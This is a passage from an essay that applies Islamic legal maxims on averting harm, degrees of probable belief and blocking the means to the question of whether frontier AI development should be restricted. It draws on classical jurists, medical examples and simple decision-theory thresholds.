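- Conditional reading, in a stricter form: forbid the activity if *H* is greater than *B* or comparable to it.

A hypothetical AI system recommends doses of medicine. It prevents 1,000 cases of serious illness a year, but its mistakes cause some new ones.

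| Cases prevented (*B*) | Cases caused (*H*) | Absolute | Ibn Abd al-Salam | Stricter conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | Forbid | Permit | Permit |
| 1,000 | 950 | Forbid | Permit | Forbid |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | Forbid | Choose or suspend | Forbid |
| 1,000 | 1,500 | Forbid | Forbid | Forbid |

If the system causes 50 cases, only the absolute reading forbids it, and a ban would leave 950 more people seriously ill every year. The two conditional rules differ only when harm and benefit are close, and a jurist who prefers the stricter one has to define "close". If the system causes 1,500 cases, every reading forbids it, and the maxim adds nothing to an ordinary comparison of harms and benefits.

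In practice, benefits and harms can seldom be measured in a single unit. Al-Haj quotes Ibn Daqiq al-Id, a jurist who died in 1302, as doubting that reason alone can establish their number, size and rank. Al-Haj also ranks religious interests above worldly ones. A jurist could therefore agree with an economist about every effect of an AI system and still judge it differently overall, for instance by giving more weight to the fact that people who relied on it became careless about prayer.

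### The argument against frontier AI

An opponent of frontier AI could use the maxim to build an argument with three premises:

1. Developing frontier AI carries a grave harm.
2. Its benefits do not clearly exceed that harm.
3. Stopping development would avert the harm.

If averting harm comes first, it follows that development should stop.

How much the opponent has to prove depends on how the maxim is read. If it is absolute, the opponent does not need the premise about benefits. That premise suits the stricter conditional rule fairly well, but it is too weak for Ibn Abd al-Salam, who would want to know that the harm is greater than the benefit. The word "clearly" also shifts the burden of proof to the developers, while the presumption of permissibility leaves it with whoever wants the prohibition.

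The first premise is strong if one looks only at the size of the harm. A catastrophe that killed most people would damage all five things the law protects, and no benefit could compensate the dead. Jurists have separate rules for weighing a harm's likelihood.

Even a grave harm needs to be weighed against a benefit only when the two cannot be separated. Developers might be able to provide much of AI's benefit with narrower systems, or with frontier systems that have better safeguards. If so, under Ibn Abd al-Salam's rule, they would need to secure the benefit and avert the harm together, and the prohibition should cover only the dangerous way of building AI.

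### When a lost benefit is a harm

The second premise treats benefits and harms as different in kind, but the distinction is unstable. Ibn Taymiyya held that omitting an obligatory good deed does harm, while omitting a recommended one only forfeits its benefit.

One measured example comes from medicine. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. Radiologists who used AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and they did so without more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but this difference was not statistically significant, so the trial is better evidence of earlier detection than of fewer later cancers.

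A hospital that kept AI out of screening for safety would delay the detection of those extra cancers. If it has a duty to offer the better test, withholding that test is a harm. The duty is plausible where the hospital can afford the system, since protecting life is one of the law's main purposes. Both choices would then involve harm, so the hospital could not decide by giving priority to averting harm and would have to look for the lesser evil.

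Ibn Taymiyya discussed two cases that suggest when a lost benefit should count heavily. A starving person must eat carrion, although it is normally forbidden, because the benefit clearly outweighs the harm. A sick person must not take an impure medicine, because the cure is uncertain and another treatment might work instead.

Al-Haj thinks this ruling on medicine was closer to correct in Ibn Taymiyya's time than it is now. Doctors can now predict the effects of insulin and certain antibiotics with near certainty. The Malikis and Hanbalis used to forbid treatment with impure substances. Later members of both schools, such as Ibn Ashur and Ibn Uthaymin, asked the same questions but, because medicine had improved, allowed such treatment when the patient definitely needed it and had no alternative.

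The same questions are useful for AI. The benefit in the Swedish trial is well documented, but two radiologists could read the images without AI. A ban on the AI would therefore lose the difference between the two results, not the whole value of screening.

The trial is much weaker evidence for the benefits of frontier AI, because the screening software is a specialised tool for reading mammograms and hospitals could keep using it if every company stopped training general-purpose systems. The benefits to weigh against a catastrophe are those that only frontier AI could bring, such as a treatment that researchers would otherwise discover decades later or never. These benefits may be enormous, but researchers cannot measure them in a trial until such treatments exist.

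*The Ninth Source*, an English text on public interest in Islamic law, advises people to give up an uncertain benefit for a definite one, and a temporary benefit for a lasting one. That is a reason to fund existing medical tools before promised cures if the two compete for money. The advice is less helpful when an uncertain benefit must be weighed against an uncertain harm. A temporary halt to frontier AI development would delay many of the benefits without destroying them, although people who died in the meantime would lose them for good.

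A developer might reply that people can misuse anything valuable, and could cite Ibn Taymiyya's observation that everyone regards rain in a drought as a mercy, even though some will use the crops to strengthen their injustice. But people in a drought have no substitute for rain. To rely on this comparison, the developer would have to show that people need frontier AI in a similar way.

### If other developers carry on

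The third premise is true only if stopping reduces the danger. Suppose one company gives up frontier AI and its rivals build the same systems a few months later. The company no longer contributes to the danger, but the public is hardly safer. The company was choosing between taking part in something harmful and leaving the field to people who might be more reckless.

Jurists have dealt with a similar choice. Islam Basics' *Priorities of The Islamic Movement in The Coming Phase* contains a ruling on guardians of orphans and trustees of endowments who could do their work only if they paid the government an unjust tax. If a trustee resigned, his replacement would make the injustice worse. He is therefore allowed to stay and pay the tax, and may even have a duty to do so. The ruling also covers a soldier who runs a fief and takes less tax from the people than others would, but keeps some of it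 to buy horses and weapons.

This is probably the best precedent for a company that says it builds frontier AI because somebody worse would otherwise do it. An important difference is that the government imposed the tax and the trustee did nothing to increase it, whereas an AI company creates some of the danger itself, and its successes may push its rivals to move faster.

Suppose the rivals alone would cause 100 units of harm. If a careful company joins them and the rivals copy its safety methods, the harm might fall to 80, and the company should take part. If its entry speeds up the race, the harm might rise to 120, and the company should stay out. The trustee's defence works only in the first case, and a company that earns its income from frontier AI is badly placed to judge which case it is in.

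Under Ibn Taymiyya's stricter condition, people may tolerate an evil to repel a worse one only if nothing else would repel it. A company worried about its rivals could study safety without training frontier systems, or press governments to restrain everyone. It would have to explain why these alternatives would fail before it could claim it had no choice.

The plea is not available for some acts. Al-Haj says murder remains forbidden even under duress, and Muhsin and colleagues say the same of killing without a valid justification. Whether the plea covers building frontier AI therefore depends largely on whether building it is more like paying an unjust tax or more like killing. Paying the tax seems the closer comparison as long as developers neither intend nor expect a catastrophe. A developer who expected its own system to cause mass deaths could not use the trustee as a precedent.

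On the absolute reading, rivals' actions are irrelevant because each company answers for its own conduct and can always abstain. This reading looks naive about consequences, but it avoids a situation in which every company reasons like the trustee and none stops, even if all of them would prefer that nobody built the systems. The argument from averting harm is therefore stronger when applied to a government that can stop every company in its territory, and stronger still when applied to several governments acting together.

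### Who gains and who bears the harm

Comparing totals also leaves out who benefits and who is harmed. In breast screening, they are largely the same women. With frontier AI, much of the profit goes to developers and investors, while a catastrophe would harm people who had never used the technology or agreed to the risk.

Muhsin and colleagues weigh one person's benefit against another person's harm, as when an owner's use of his property harms others more than it benefits him. But they forbid killing a dying patient for organs that would save other people, on the grounds that averting harm comes first. Ibn Abd al-Salam's rule could permit the killing if it were applied only by adding up benefits and harms, since the organs might save several people and the patient was already dying. Al-Haj states more generally that people may not save themselves by sacrificing someone else, or protect their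 own wealth by giving away another person's.

Jurists' debate over whether an army may attack an enemy that is using human shields shows how the priority applies when an action harms some people to help others. Ibn Taymiyya reported unanimous agreement that the army may attack if there is no other way to protect the Muslims from harm. Jurists disagreed about cases where there was no such danger and the attack would only serve the aims of the war. They found it easier to justify harm to bystanders when it averted another harm than when it secured a benefit. By that standard, a developer who puts the public at risk has a better case if the system is needed to end an epidemic than if it would make office work cheaper.

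## How likely must a harm be? Certainty, probability and mere possibility

Before jurists weigh a harm against a benefit, they ask whether the harm is likely enough to count. They judge this on a scale of belief that they also use to assess other matters, such as witness testimony and the purity of water.

### The ladder of belief

*When Must a Patient Seek Healthcare?* (Qureshi and Padela, 2016) explains the scale using the colour of a balloon. Someone whose evidence rules out every colour but red has certainty (*yaqin*) that the balloon is red. Someone with poor eyesight may think it is red but admit that he could be wrong, which is probable belief (*zann*). If he cannot decide whether it is red, he is in even doubt (*shakk*). If the evidence favours another colour, the thought that it might still be red is a slight supposition (*wahm*).

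Preponderant belief (*ghalabat al-zann*) is the stronger part of probable belief. *Abiding By Conjecture In Jurisprudential Rules* (Al Jassim, 2025) quotes a definition of it as a belief with which the heart is at ease. All these terms describe a person's state of mind, so a doctor and a patient can hold different degrees of belief about the same illness.

Modern teachers often add percentages. Al-Haj, in *QWD023 Coherence of Sharia*, a recorded lecture, gives the following figures.

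| Rung | Meaning | Al-Haj's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | The opposite cannot be true | 100% (or 0%) |
| Probable belief | One side outweighs the other | 51–99% |
| Even doubt | Neither side outweighs the other | 50% |
| Slight supposition | The weaker side | 1–49% |

These figures are teaching aids. Al-Haj says he is simplifying and that people have no meter in their minds for such things. A blog post, *Legal Maxim 2* (2012), quotes the thirteenth-century jurist al-Nawawi as saying that doubt in most of fiqh means wavering, "be it 50/50 or 70/30". The translator almost certainly added the numbers, because a nearly identical Arabic definition in Al Jassim's article gives no figures and states only that the two possibilities may be equal or one may outweigh the other.

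Authors also divide the levels of probability differently. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Raquib and Qazi (2026) distinguish what is highly probable from what is likely. Al-Haj treats "most likely" as preponderant belief, so 55% confidence may be enough to meet his definition.

Al-Nawawi's definition creates a larger difference, because it counts as doubt much of what the ladder calls probable belief.

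### What doubt cannot remove

Using the toilet cancels the washing required for prayer. Under the maxim that certainty does not give way to doubt, a woman who is sure she washed but cannot remember whether she has used the toilet since may still pray. If she is sure she used the toilet but cannot remember washing afterwards, she must wash before praying.

Suppose she thinks it 70% likely that she used the toilet after washing. On the ladder this is probable belief, which a maxim about doubt would not obviously cover, but under al-Nawawi's wider definition it is still doubt, so her washing remains valid. The choice of definition matters for new technology because the presumption of permissibility is the same kind of starting point. A developer who relied on the wider definition could concede that a system would probably do harm and still argue that it was lawful.

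Hadiths give two different rules for a worshipper who does not know whether he has prayed three units or four. Under one, he must ignore the doubt and build on what is certain, which is three. Under the other, he should work out which number is right and continue from there. Al-Haj reports that Hanbalis of the school's middle period combined the two. An imam could follow his best judgement because the congregation would correct him, while someone praying alone had to take the lower number. Later Hanbalis preferred the lower number for everyone. The older view makes good sense, since acting on a less certain belief is safer when someone can catch the mistake.

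### When probable belief is enough

Al Jassim explains that the law lets people act on probable belief when they cannot be certain, because otherwise it would demand more than they can do. A traveller who cannot see the Kaaba prays in the direction he judges to be right. Someone who is fasting may eat once he has a preponderant belief that the sun has set. In such matters jurists treat preponderant belief as knowledge.

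Probability can displace a presumption, such as the presumption that a missing husband is still alive. In some circumstances Hanbalis let his wife remarry after four years, because by then he has probably died. Al-Haj notes that many scholars have revised the rules for such wives, since a man who is alive today can usually telephone or send an email.

The Hanbali jurist Ibn Rajab (d. 1393) studied these conflicts between a presumption and the evidence against it. Formal proof always overrides the presumption, as when two credible witnesses testify that the occupant of some land has sold it. Weaker evidence overrides it in some cases, such as the missing husband's, but not in others. A man who thinks he most likely divorced his wife is still married, and al-Haj says this holds even if he is 99% sure. Hanbalis disagree about a dish that a dog has put its head in when nobody saw whether the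 dog licked it.

Hanbali jurists also disagreed about selling grapes to someone who might make wine from them. Most held that the sale was unlawful only if the seller knew what the buyer would do. Ibn Taymiyya thought preponderant belief was enough. He pointed out that these jurists already forbade renting property to a tenant who would probably use it for something unlawful, and he saw no reason to treat sales differently. His argument is persuasive, and it would also apply to a company that sells an AI system to a customer who will probably use it for fraud.

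Someone who objects to a new technology therefore needs more than an estimated probability of harm. Such an estimate is evidence against a presumption, and jurists do not always let strong evidence defeat a presumption. The modern Hanbali scholar al-Sa'di gave a general rule that strong indications take priority over the original assumption, but he left jurists to decide which indications are strong.

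### Suppositions and rare cases

Jurists normally disregard slight suppositions. Al-Haj derives this from the maxim on certainty, reasoning that if an even chance cannot displace what is certain, a smaller chance cannot either. Article 42 of the Mecelle similarly gives effect to what commonly happens, not to what rarely happens.

The rule can have harsh results. When a pregnant woman died, the dominant Hanbali view did not allow anyone to cut her open to save the fetus, because the sanctity of her body was certain and the survival of the fetus was only a supposition. Many other scholars allowed the operation, and al-Haj, though he follows the Hanbali school, admits he is uncomfortable with its position. An ultrasound can now show whether the fetus is alive, so a jurist today would seldom have to rely on supposition.

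Mere supposition is sometimes enough. A traveller who has no water may purify himself with clean earth instead. Shafi'is hold that this dry ablution becomes void if he then merely supposes that water is nearby, for instance because riders who might be carrying some have come into view. Looking for water usually takes little effort, which may be why so weak a belief is enough.

### Whether a graver harm needs less proof

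The Qur'an lets a sick person postpone the Ramadan fast (2:184). Al Jassim reads the verse as covering anyone who has a preponderant belief that fasting will cause hardship, so a patient need not wait for the hardship to begin. Shafi'is go further on washing: if a physician says that water will very probably make a patient ill, they forbid the patient to use it and require dry ablution instead.

In both cases, fear of harm overrides a definite duty before any harm has occurred. But the fear must be well founded, and neither ruling shows that a harm less likely than not is enough to override a duty.

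A hadith about a march to Mecca suggests that a ruling can become stricter as danger approaches. The Prophet told his companions that they were near the enemy and would be stronger if they broke their fast. Only some did. At a later camp he told them that they would meet the enemy in the morning, and this time he ordered them to eat.

Some rulings suggest that the severity of a harm matters too. Shafi'is generally regard medical treatment as optional, and one of their authorities reports a claim of consensus on this, but some of them made it obligatory for a person with a wound feared to be fatal. According to *Statistical Evaluation of Conduciveness in Sadd al-Dharāʾiʿ* (Shamsuddin, 2024), Ibn Taymiyya held that acts which only occasionally lead to something forbidden are themselves forbidden unless a greater benefit outweighs that danger. The paper also cites a modern scholar, al-Burhani,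 who thought that the link between an act and a harm could be strong because the harm was frequent or because it was dangerous.

Ibn Qudama (d. 1223), a Hanbali, forbade any medicine that would very probably kill the patient or drive him mad. He acknowledged an argument for also forbidding a useful medicine that would probably be safe, since taking it still risks death. He rejected that argument because people have reason to fear some harm from many medicines, and take them to avoid something worse.

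Modern decision theory has a simple way to relate likelihood to gravity. Let *p* be the probability of harm, *a* the cost of restricting something that would have been harmless, and *b* the cost of allowing something that turns out to be harmful. Restriction has the lower expected cost when

*p* > *a* / (*a* + *b*)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which is also the modern percentage for evenly balanced doubt. If wrongly allowing the harm is 99 times as bad as wrongly restricting the activity, the threshold falls to 1%. The threshold can also rise under the same formula. A rule that keeps a couple married even when a divorce is 99% likely makes sense if wrongly ending a marriage is at least 99 times as bad as wrongly continuing it.

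The jurists did not calculate in this way, and they had other concerns. Al-Haj says, for example, that worshippers would become obsessive if every later doubt could reopen a finished prayer. Still, their rulings fit the general idea that the standard of proof depends on how serious a mistake would be. The rulings give much less support to a 1% threshold for banning something useful. Ibn Qudama and the Hanbalis who refused to operate on a dead woman were both dealing with cases where a life was at stake, and neither let a mere possibility decide the ruling.

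### How doctors and jurists judge likelihood

Medicine is a useful test because doctors often have figures for the likelihood of harm and cure. Qureshi and Padela asked when a patient must accept treatment, so that refusing would be a sin. They compared clinicians' methods with the authoritative manuals of the four Sunni schools.

| School | Usual status of treatment | When it becomes obligatory | Whose judgement counts |
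|---|---|---|---|
| Hanafi | Permitted | The patient is certain that it will work | The patient's |
| Maliki | Permitted | Its benefit is certain and going without it would be fatal | The physician's |
| Shafi'i | Recommended | Its benefit is certain or, for some jurists, highly probable | The physician's or the patient's |
| Hanbali | Permitted, but patience is better | The school's main view does not make it obligatory | Not a central question |

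According to Hanafi manuals, a person who starves himself to death sins because eating would certainly have saved him. A patient who dies after refusing medicine does not sin, because the medicine might have failed and he might have recovered without it. The fifteenth-century Hanafi al-Simawi made an exception for a patient who knew from personal experience that a treatment worked.

Clinicians first consider what would happen if the patient went untreated. They look for studies that followed similar patients over time, and for trials in which one group received a placebo. They grade this evidence from Level I, the best studies, down to Level V, which includes expert opinion and single cases. Strong and consistent evidence leads to a firm recommendation, while weak evidence leaves more to the patient's preferences. A doctor may also recommend a treatment with only marginal evidence of benefit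 if it is fairly safe and the disease is dangerous. The seriousness of a harm thus lowers the standard of proof more readily for a doctor's recommendation than for a jurist's obligation. This is reasonable because doctors do not tell patients that ignoring their advice is a sin.

Qureshi and Padela work through the case of a 15-year-old with the symptoms of appendicitis. He can be certain that he is in pain, but he cannot know from experience that surgery will save his life. A surgeon has seen and read about many such patients. Al-Ghazali (d. 1111) argued that repeated observation can produce certainty, as when a physician learns that the plant scammony is a laxative. By that standard the surgeon, but not the boy, can be certain that surgery will save his life. The operation may therefore be obligatory if the physician's knowledge counts, but not under the Hanafi rule.

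The authors suggest that jurists should adopt clinical standards of evidence. They acknowledge that earlier jurists may have avoided numbers to leave room for individual circumstances, or because medicine in their day was imprecise.

Clinical statistics do not fit the ladder easily, however. Suppose excellent trials show that an operation reduces deaths from 10% to 5%. A surgeon may be practically certain of the reduction. But of every 100 patients who have the operation, 90 would have survived without it, five die despite it, and only five are saved by it. The benefit is close to certain for the group but less likely than not for any one patient. A Hanafi patient wants to know whether the operation will save him, but grades of evidence measure how sure researchers can be of the reduction across the group.

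Statistical significance cannot establish where a treatment's benefit falls on the scale from certainty to mere possibility. Qureshi and Padela describe a p-value as the probability that a finding is due to chance, which is a common mistake. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the treatment had no effect, so a tiny p-value can accompany a tiny benefit.

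Raquib and Qazi doubt that medical claims rank high in certainty. They place most at even doubt or ordinary probability, and some at only slight supposition. Their evidence includes the misdiagnosis of nearly a quarter of patients with Parkinson's disease, unpredictable side effects, and theories about entities that nobody can see directly. But a doctor who is wrong about why a drug works can still be right about how often it works. Raquib and Qazi themselves want people to judge treatments by whether they bring relief, and a well-run trial measures that.

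### Measuring how often an act leads to harm

Shamsuddin wants jurists to use statistics when they block the means to harm, because the doctrine depends on how strongly a permitted act leads to a forbidden result. At present, he says, jurists mostly estimate this by personal judgement, so their rulings can be inconsistent. He proposes six steps:

1. Collect data on the act and its results from a representative sample.
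2. Check that the data are reliable.
3. Summarise them.
4. Test how strongly the act and the harm are related, and which factors predict the harm.
5. Interpret the results in the light of the law's purposes.
6. Decide whether to block the act.

His example is an imaginary social media platform that might encourage immodesty and illicit relationships. Researchers would survey Muslim users about their habits and any forbidden behaviour, compare the answers with the platform's records where possible, and look for features associated with misuse. Scholars could then issue guidelines, restrict particular features or advise Muslims to stay away.

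The proposal would improve on guesswork, and it includes regular reviews as technology changes. It would also let jurists restrict one harmful feature without condemning a whole platform. But a correlation would not prove that a feature caused the misconduct, since people already looking for illicit relationships might choose platforms that have it. Shamsuddin also calls for clear thresholds without proposing any, so a jurist who learned that 8% of users had misused the platform would still not know whether to block it.

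The larger limitation is that the method relies on past frequencies. Researchers can survey users only about things that have already happened to them. Suppose developers have released 1,000 AI systems without a catastrophe. If every release carried the same independent risk, statisticians could say with 95% confidence that the risk was below about 0.3% per release. But the next system may be far more capable than those 1,000, and then their record would be weak evidence about its risk. Researchers could not use that record to show that the new system is safe, and with no catastrophes to count, they could not use past frequencies to show that it is dangerous either.

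Al-Burhani's remark about dangerous outcomes partly addresses the problem, and Shamsuddin cites it in support of setting thresholds. But his six steps measure only frequency. Jurists would have to consider severity when they interpret the results, so the hardest part of the decision would still depend on personal judgement.

### Risk, uncertainty and probable belief

Economists distinguish risk, which people can quantify, from uncertainty, which they must judge subjectively. Al-Zarqa and Al-Suhaibani (2025), in *Decision Under Risk and Uncertainty in Fiqh and Economics*, apply this distinction to *zann* (conjecture). They conclude that acting on well-founded conjecture is permissible and even necessary, and they recommend teaching jurists statistics. They also warn against relying too heavily on modern forecasting tools, because some uncertainty always remains.

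Probable belief in Islamic law covers both risk, where the probability is known, and cases where it is not. A doctor may know that a drug helps 70% of patients, but a traveller working out the direction of prayer from the stars, or a judge deciding whether a missing man is dead, usually has no such figure. Al Jassim quotes a definition of probable belief as reaching the answer by means of some sign, and a sign need not be a statistic. A jurist could therefore judge a speculative harm, one with no past record, to be probable if the signs were strong enough. An AI system's behaviour in tests might be such a sign.

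The difficulty is greater when experts think that a catastrophe is possible but unlikely. If they put the chance at 5% and the jurist trusts them, the belief that the catastrophe will happen is a slight supposition, which jurists normally disregard. But the jurist can have a preponderant belief, or even certainty, that the system exposes people to a 5% chance of death. Whether the harm is likely enough to count therefore depends on whether the jurist defines it as the catastrophe or as the exposure to it.

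In discussing medicine, Ibn Qudama took seriously the argument that a patient must not expose himself to death, which supports the view that exposure to risk matters. His discussion also shows why jurists cannot treat every exposure as a harm. Almost everything exposes somebody to a small chance of death, so they would have to abandon the rule about slight suppositions and forbid most medicines along with frontier AI. Ibn Qudama allowed the exposure because the patient was trying to escape a worse harm. A developer who wanted the same permission would have to name the harm that the public escapes by accepting the risk.

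## Blocking the means: how it works and why the schools disagree

Blocking the means (*sadd al-dhara'i*) gives jurists a ground for forbidding a lawful act that leads to a harm they find likely enough to count. Jurists have applied it to insults, wells and sales on credit, and have disagreed for more than a thousand years about how widely it applies.

### The three parts

Abdul Majid (2023), in *Al-Dharā'iʿ dalam Ijtihad Menurut al-Qarāfiyy dan al-Shāṭibiyy*, follows al-Burhani in dividing every case into three parts:

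- The means is an act that is lawful in itself, such as selling something on credit.
- The link is a strong expectation that the act will lead to something else.
- The end is the forbidden thing it leads to, which must be something that could really happen.

According to Shamsuddin, al-Burhani adds that the means must be within the person's control and must have some benefit of its own.

Most disputes are about the link, because nobody can see it. Sometimes it becomes clear only when the harm happens. Otherwise the jurist has to rely on an expectation of harm, and Abdul Majid describes four situations where one may exist. A man digs a pit behind his door so that visitors will fall in. A trader makes an honest sale of a kind that others commonly use to disguise a loan. A Muslim insults an idol, and its worshippers insult God in return, though the Muslim never wanted that. A farmer sprays vegetables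 to kill insects, and the spray poisons whoever eats the vegetables. The farmer may use the spray if nobody expects it to poison people.

A developer whose chatbot helps a fraudster is much like the Muslim who insulted the idol, since someone else commits the wrong. An accident with an autonomous system is more like the case of the poisoned vegetables. Good intentions would not settle either case.

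Abdul Majid, like al-Burhani, treats the link between a means and a harm as stronger when the harm is graver, as well as when it is more frequent. He ranks harm to religion above harm to life, life above intellect, and intellect above property. He also treats harm to many people as graver than harm to a few, and deliberate harm as graver than accidental harm. A jurist using this approach could block a means that seldom leads to harm if the harm was mass death, but the ranking doesn't establish how rare a harm must be before blocking is no longer justified.

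### Harmful acts, legal tricks and personal caution

The law treats drinking wine as an evil in its own right, so it is not a means in this sense. Ibn al-Qayyim (d. 1350), Ibn Taymiyya's best-known student, however, included wine and fornication in his list of means, since they lead to drunkenness and confused paternity. The twentieth-century Egyptian jurist Muhammad Abu Zahra objected that these acts are the evils themselves. The distinction matters because a ban on something evil in itself is lifted only in cases of necessity, whereas Ibn al-Qayyim held that a thing forbidden only as a means becomes lawful when it is needed for a greater benefit. A suitor, for example, may look at the woman he hopes to marry.

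A legal trick (*hila*, plural *hiyal*) is a lawful act that someone uses to get round a prohibition. For example, a man who has divorced his wife three times may not remarry her until she has been married to someone else, so he asks a friend to marry and then divorce her. The friend's marriage is a trick because the friend intends it to get round this rule, whereas blocking the means can also restrict people who intend nothing wrong.

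*The Tenth Source*, a companion text to *The Ninth Source*, explains that intentions decide a person's reward or punishment in the next life, while results decide whether an act is lawful in this one. In its example, a trader who cuts his prices purely to hurt a competitor sins, but his sales are valid because customers benefit and prices may fall generally.

The hadith Shamsuddin cites in support of the doctrine, "Leave that which makes you doubt for that which does not make you doubt," is weak support because it advises personal caution. Someone who has a doubt can follow it without stopping anyone else, whereas a mufti's ruling that blocks a means also covers people who have no doubts.

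### The evidence from scripture

The main proof text, Quran 6:108, forbids Muslims to insult the idolaters' gods, in case the idolaters insult God in return. Muslims had no duty to respect idols, so the insult was wrong only because of the expected reply. *The Tenth Source* reports that the idolaters had threatened to insult God in this way.

Another verse (2:104) told Muslims who wanted the Prophet's attention to say *unzurna*, "look at us", instead of *ra'ina*, "attend to us". The Muslims had meant no harm by *ra'ina*, but some Jews in Medina used the same word to abuse him.

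The hadiths include similar cases. The Prophet did not execute the hypocrites, people who had professed Islam insincerely, because his enemies would have said that Muhammad killed his companions. He forbade lenders to accept gifts from borrowers unless they deducted the value from the debt, since a borrower could give a gift in exchange for more time to repay, which would amount to interest. He also suspended the amputation of thieves' hands during military expeditions so that offenders would not defect to the enemy. Ibn al-Qayyim collected about ninety-nine proofs of this kind.

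He also argued from common sense. A king contradicts himself if he forbids his soldiers something but allows everything that leads to it, and a doctor who wants to cure an illness forbids the patient whatever would bring it back. The argument works best when an act leads only to the forbidden result. Most lawful acts lead to several results, and forbidding those acts also prevents the good ones.

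The two verses require Muslims to give up very little. Someone who gives up *ra'ina* has another word to use, and a Muslim loses nothing of value by not insulting an idol. The link to harm was also strong in both cases, because the idolaters had made a threat and the abuse had already begun. The verses therefore support a minor restriction against a known danger, but they are much weaker authority for giving up something valuable because of a danger that a jurist only suspects.

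### Three ways of sorting the means

Jurists drew up several classifications to show which means they should block. The three best known have different bases.

| Jurist | Basis | Class | Case | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Qarafi | Agreement among jurists | Agreed blocked | Digging a well in a public road | Forbidden |
| | | Agreed open | Growing grapes | Permitted |
| | | Disputed | Selling on credit and buying back for less | Malikis forbid it, al-Shafi'i permits it |
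| Ibn al-Qayyim | Design, intention and balance of harm | Harmful by design | Drinking wine | Forbidden |
| | | Lawful, but used for a forbidden end | Marrying a woman so that her former husband can take her back | Forbidden |
| | | Lawful and innocently meant, but more harmful than beneficial | Insulting idols in front of their worshippers | Forbidden |
| | | Lawful, and more beneficial than harmful | Looking at a prospective bride | Permitted |
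| Al-Shatibi | Likelihood of harm | Certain | Digging a well behind the door of a dark house | Forbidden |
| | | Rare | Digging a well where people would not normally fall in | Permitted |
| | | Probable | Selling arms during civil strife, or grapes to a winemaker | Forbidden |
| | | Frequent but not probable | Selling on credit and buying back for less | Disputed |

Al-Qarafi's list records jurists' positions in his time, so it cannot determine the status of something they have never discussed. To use Ibn al-Qayyim's list, a jurist must know what people intend. In *Theory and Application of Sadd al-Dhara'i' (Blocking the Means) in Shafi'iyya School*, Salleh, Kashim and colleagues (2019) connect this requirement with the Hanbali school's general attention to intention, and contrast it with the approach of al-Shatibi, who judged acts by their outward results.

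Al-Shatibi's classification is the most useful for a new technology because it separates cases that look alike. A farmer may grow grapes even though someone will turn some of them into wine, but he may not sell them to a man who will probably do so. Digging a well can likewise be lawful or unlawful depending on where it is, and someone who digs one where a visitor is bound to fall in must also pay for the injury.

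Rare harms do not count in this scheme. That is sensible for a well or for food that occasionally makes someone ill, but the scheme has no separate class for a rare harm that would kill millions. A jurist who wanted to block the means to such a harm would have to consider how severe it is, as Abdul Majid does.

### The deferred sale

The case that divided the schools most sharply is a pair of sales:

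1. A trader sells a customer a cloak for ten dirhams, payable in a month.
2. Before the month is up, perhaps within minutes, the trader buys the cloak back for five dirhams in cash.
3. At the end of the month, the customer pays the ten dirhams.

The trader has his cloak back, and the customer has received five dirhams and paid ten, exactly as if he had borrowed five for a month at 100% interest. Lending at interest is usury (*riba*), which the Qur'an forbids, but each sale would be lawful by itself. Most schools call this arrangement *ina*. Malikis discuss it under the heading of deferred sales. Al-Qarafi said they disagreed with al-Shafi'i on a thousand questions in that subject.

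Some of these cases involve no visible interest. Abdul Majid gives the example of a man who sells two articles for 200 ringgit, payable in a month, and then buys one of them back for 100 in cash. He has parted with one article and 100 ringgit. Of the 200 he will receive, half repays the cash and half pays for the article. He has therefore combined a sale with a loan, which a hadith forbids, because the price of the article could conceal a charge for the loan. Malikis treat him as having done this on purpose even if he did not.

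Malik forbade the sale of the cloak because many people used such sales to lend at interest. Al-Shafi'i held that both sales were valid. In *al-Umm*, his main work on law, he argued that only something in a contract itself can invalidate it. The parties' earlier or later actions, common practice and a judge's assumptions do not count. In his view, only God knows hidden intentions. If the trader and the customer meant to evade the ban on usury, they have sinned, but a court should still enforce their sales.

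*The Tenth Source* locates the dispute in al-Shatibi's class of harms that are frequent but not probable. Suppose that 300 of every 1,000 such sales are disguised loans. Any one sale is more likely to be honest than not, since the customer may have changed his mind about a cloak that has lost value since he wore it. A jurist who judges each sale separately has no reason to doubt it, while one who considers all the sales together sees 300 usurious loans. Malik's rule stops those loans but also blocks the 700 honest sales, while al-Shafi'i's allows both.

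Drawing on al-Shatibi, *The Tenth Source* gives three reasons for Malik's choice:

1. Malik looked at what actually happens and not at intentions. When an act produces many evils, people should guard against them as they would against a probable evil, because averting harm comes before securing benefit.
2. Two principles conflict, the original permission to trade and the duty to protect people from harm. The number of harms tips the balance towards protection.
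3. The Prophet himself forbade several lawful things that often lead to evil without making it probable. He told men not to be alone with unrelated women, for example, and not to propose to a woman in her waiting period after a marriage, when she might lie about whether it had ended.

The argument from the Prophet's own prohibitions is the best of the three, because it shows that a harm need not be more likely than not before the law acts. A Shafi'i can answer that those prohibitions come from the Prophet, and that a jurist has no authority to add to them. The other two arguments would persuade only someone who already thought that many lesser risks add up to a reason for a ban.

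The question is still disputed in banking. Islamic banks in Malaysia, a mainly Shafi'i country, have offered personal finance through sales of this type, which most jurists in the Gulf reject.

### What Hanafis and Shafi'is do in practice

*The Tenth Source* says Abu Hanifa, like al-Shafi'i, defended the sale on the ground that only certain or probable evidence can displace the original permission. The Hanafi manuals are stricter. The *Hidaya* of al-Marghinani (d. 1197), one of the school's standard textbooks, does not let a seller buy his goods back for less before the buyer has paid for them. Al-Marghinani cites a report that the Prophet's widow Aisha condemned such a deal, and he argues that once the two prices cancel out, the seller keeps a surplus he has given nothing for. Hanafis thus reach Malik's result in the central case without calling it blocking the means.

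Shafi'is also restrict lawful acts because of what they lead to. They forbid selling weapons to an enemy. They advise people excused from the Friday prayer, such as the sick and travellers, to say their noon prayer discreetly, and people excused from fasting to eat out of sight, so that nobody accuses them of neglecting their duties. Al-Shafi'i held that when several people kill one victim, all may be executed. Salleh and colleagues trace this ruling partly to the caliph Umar's practice and partly to the fear that murderers would otherwise work in groups to escape punishment.

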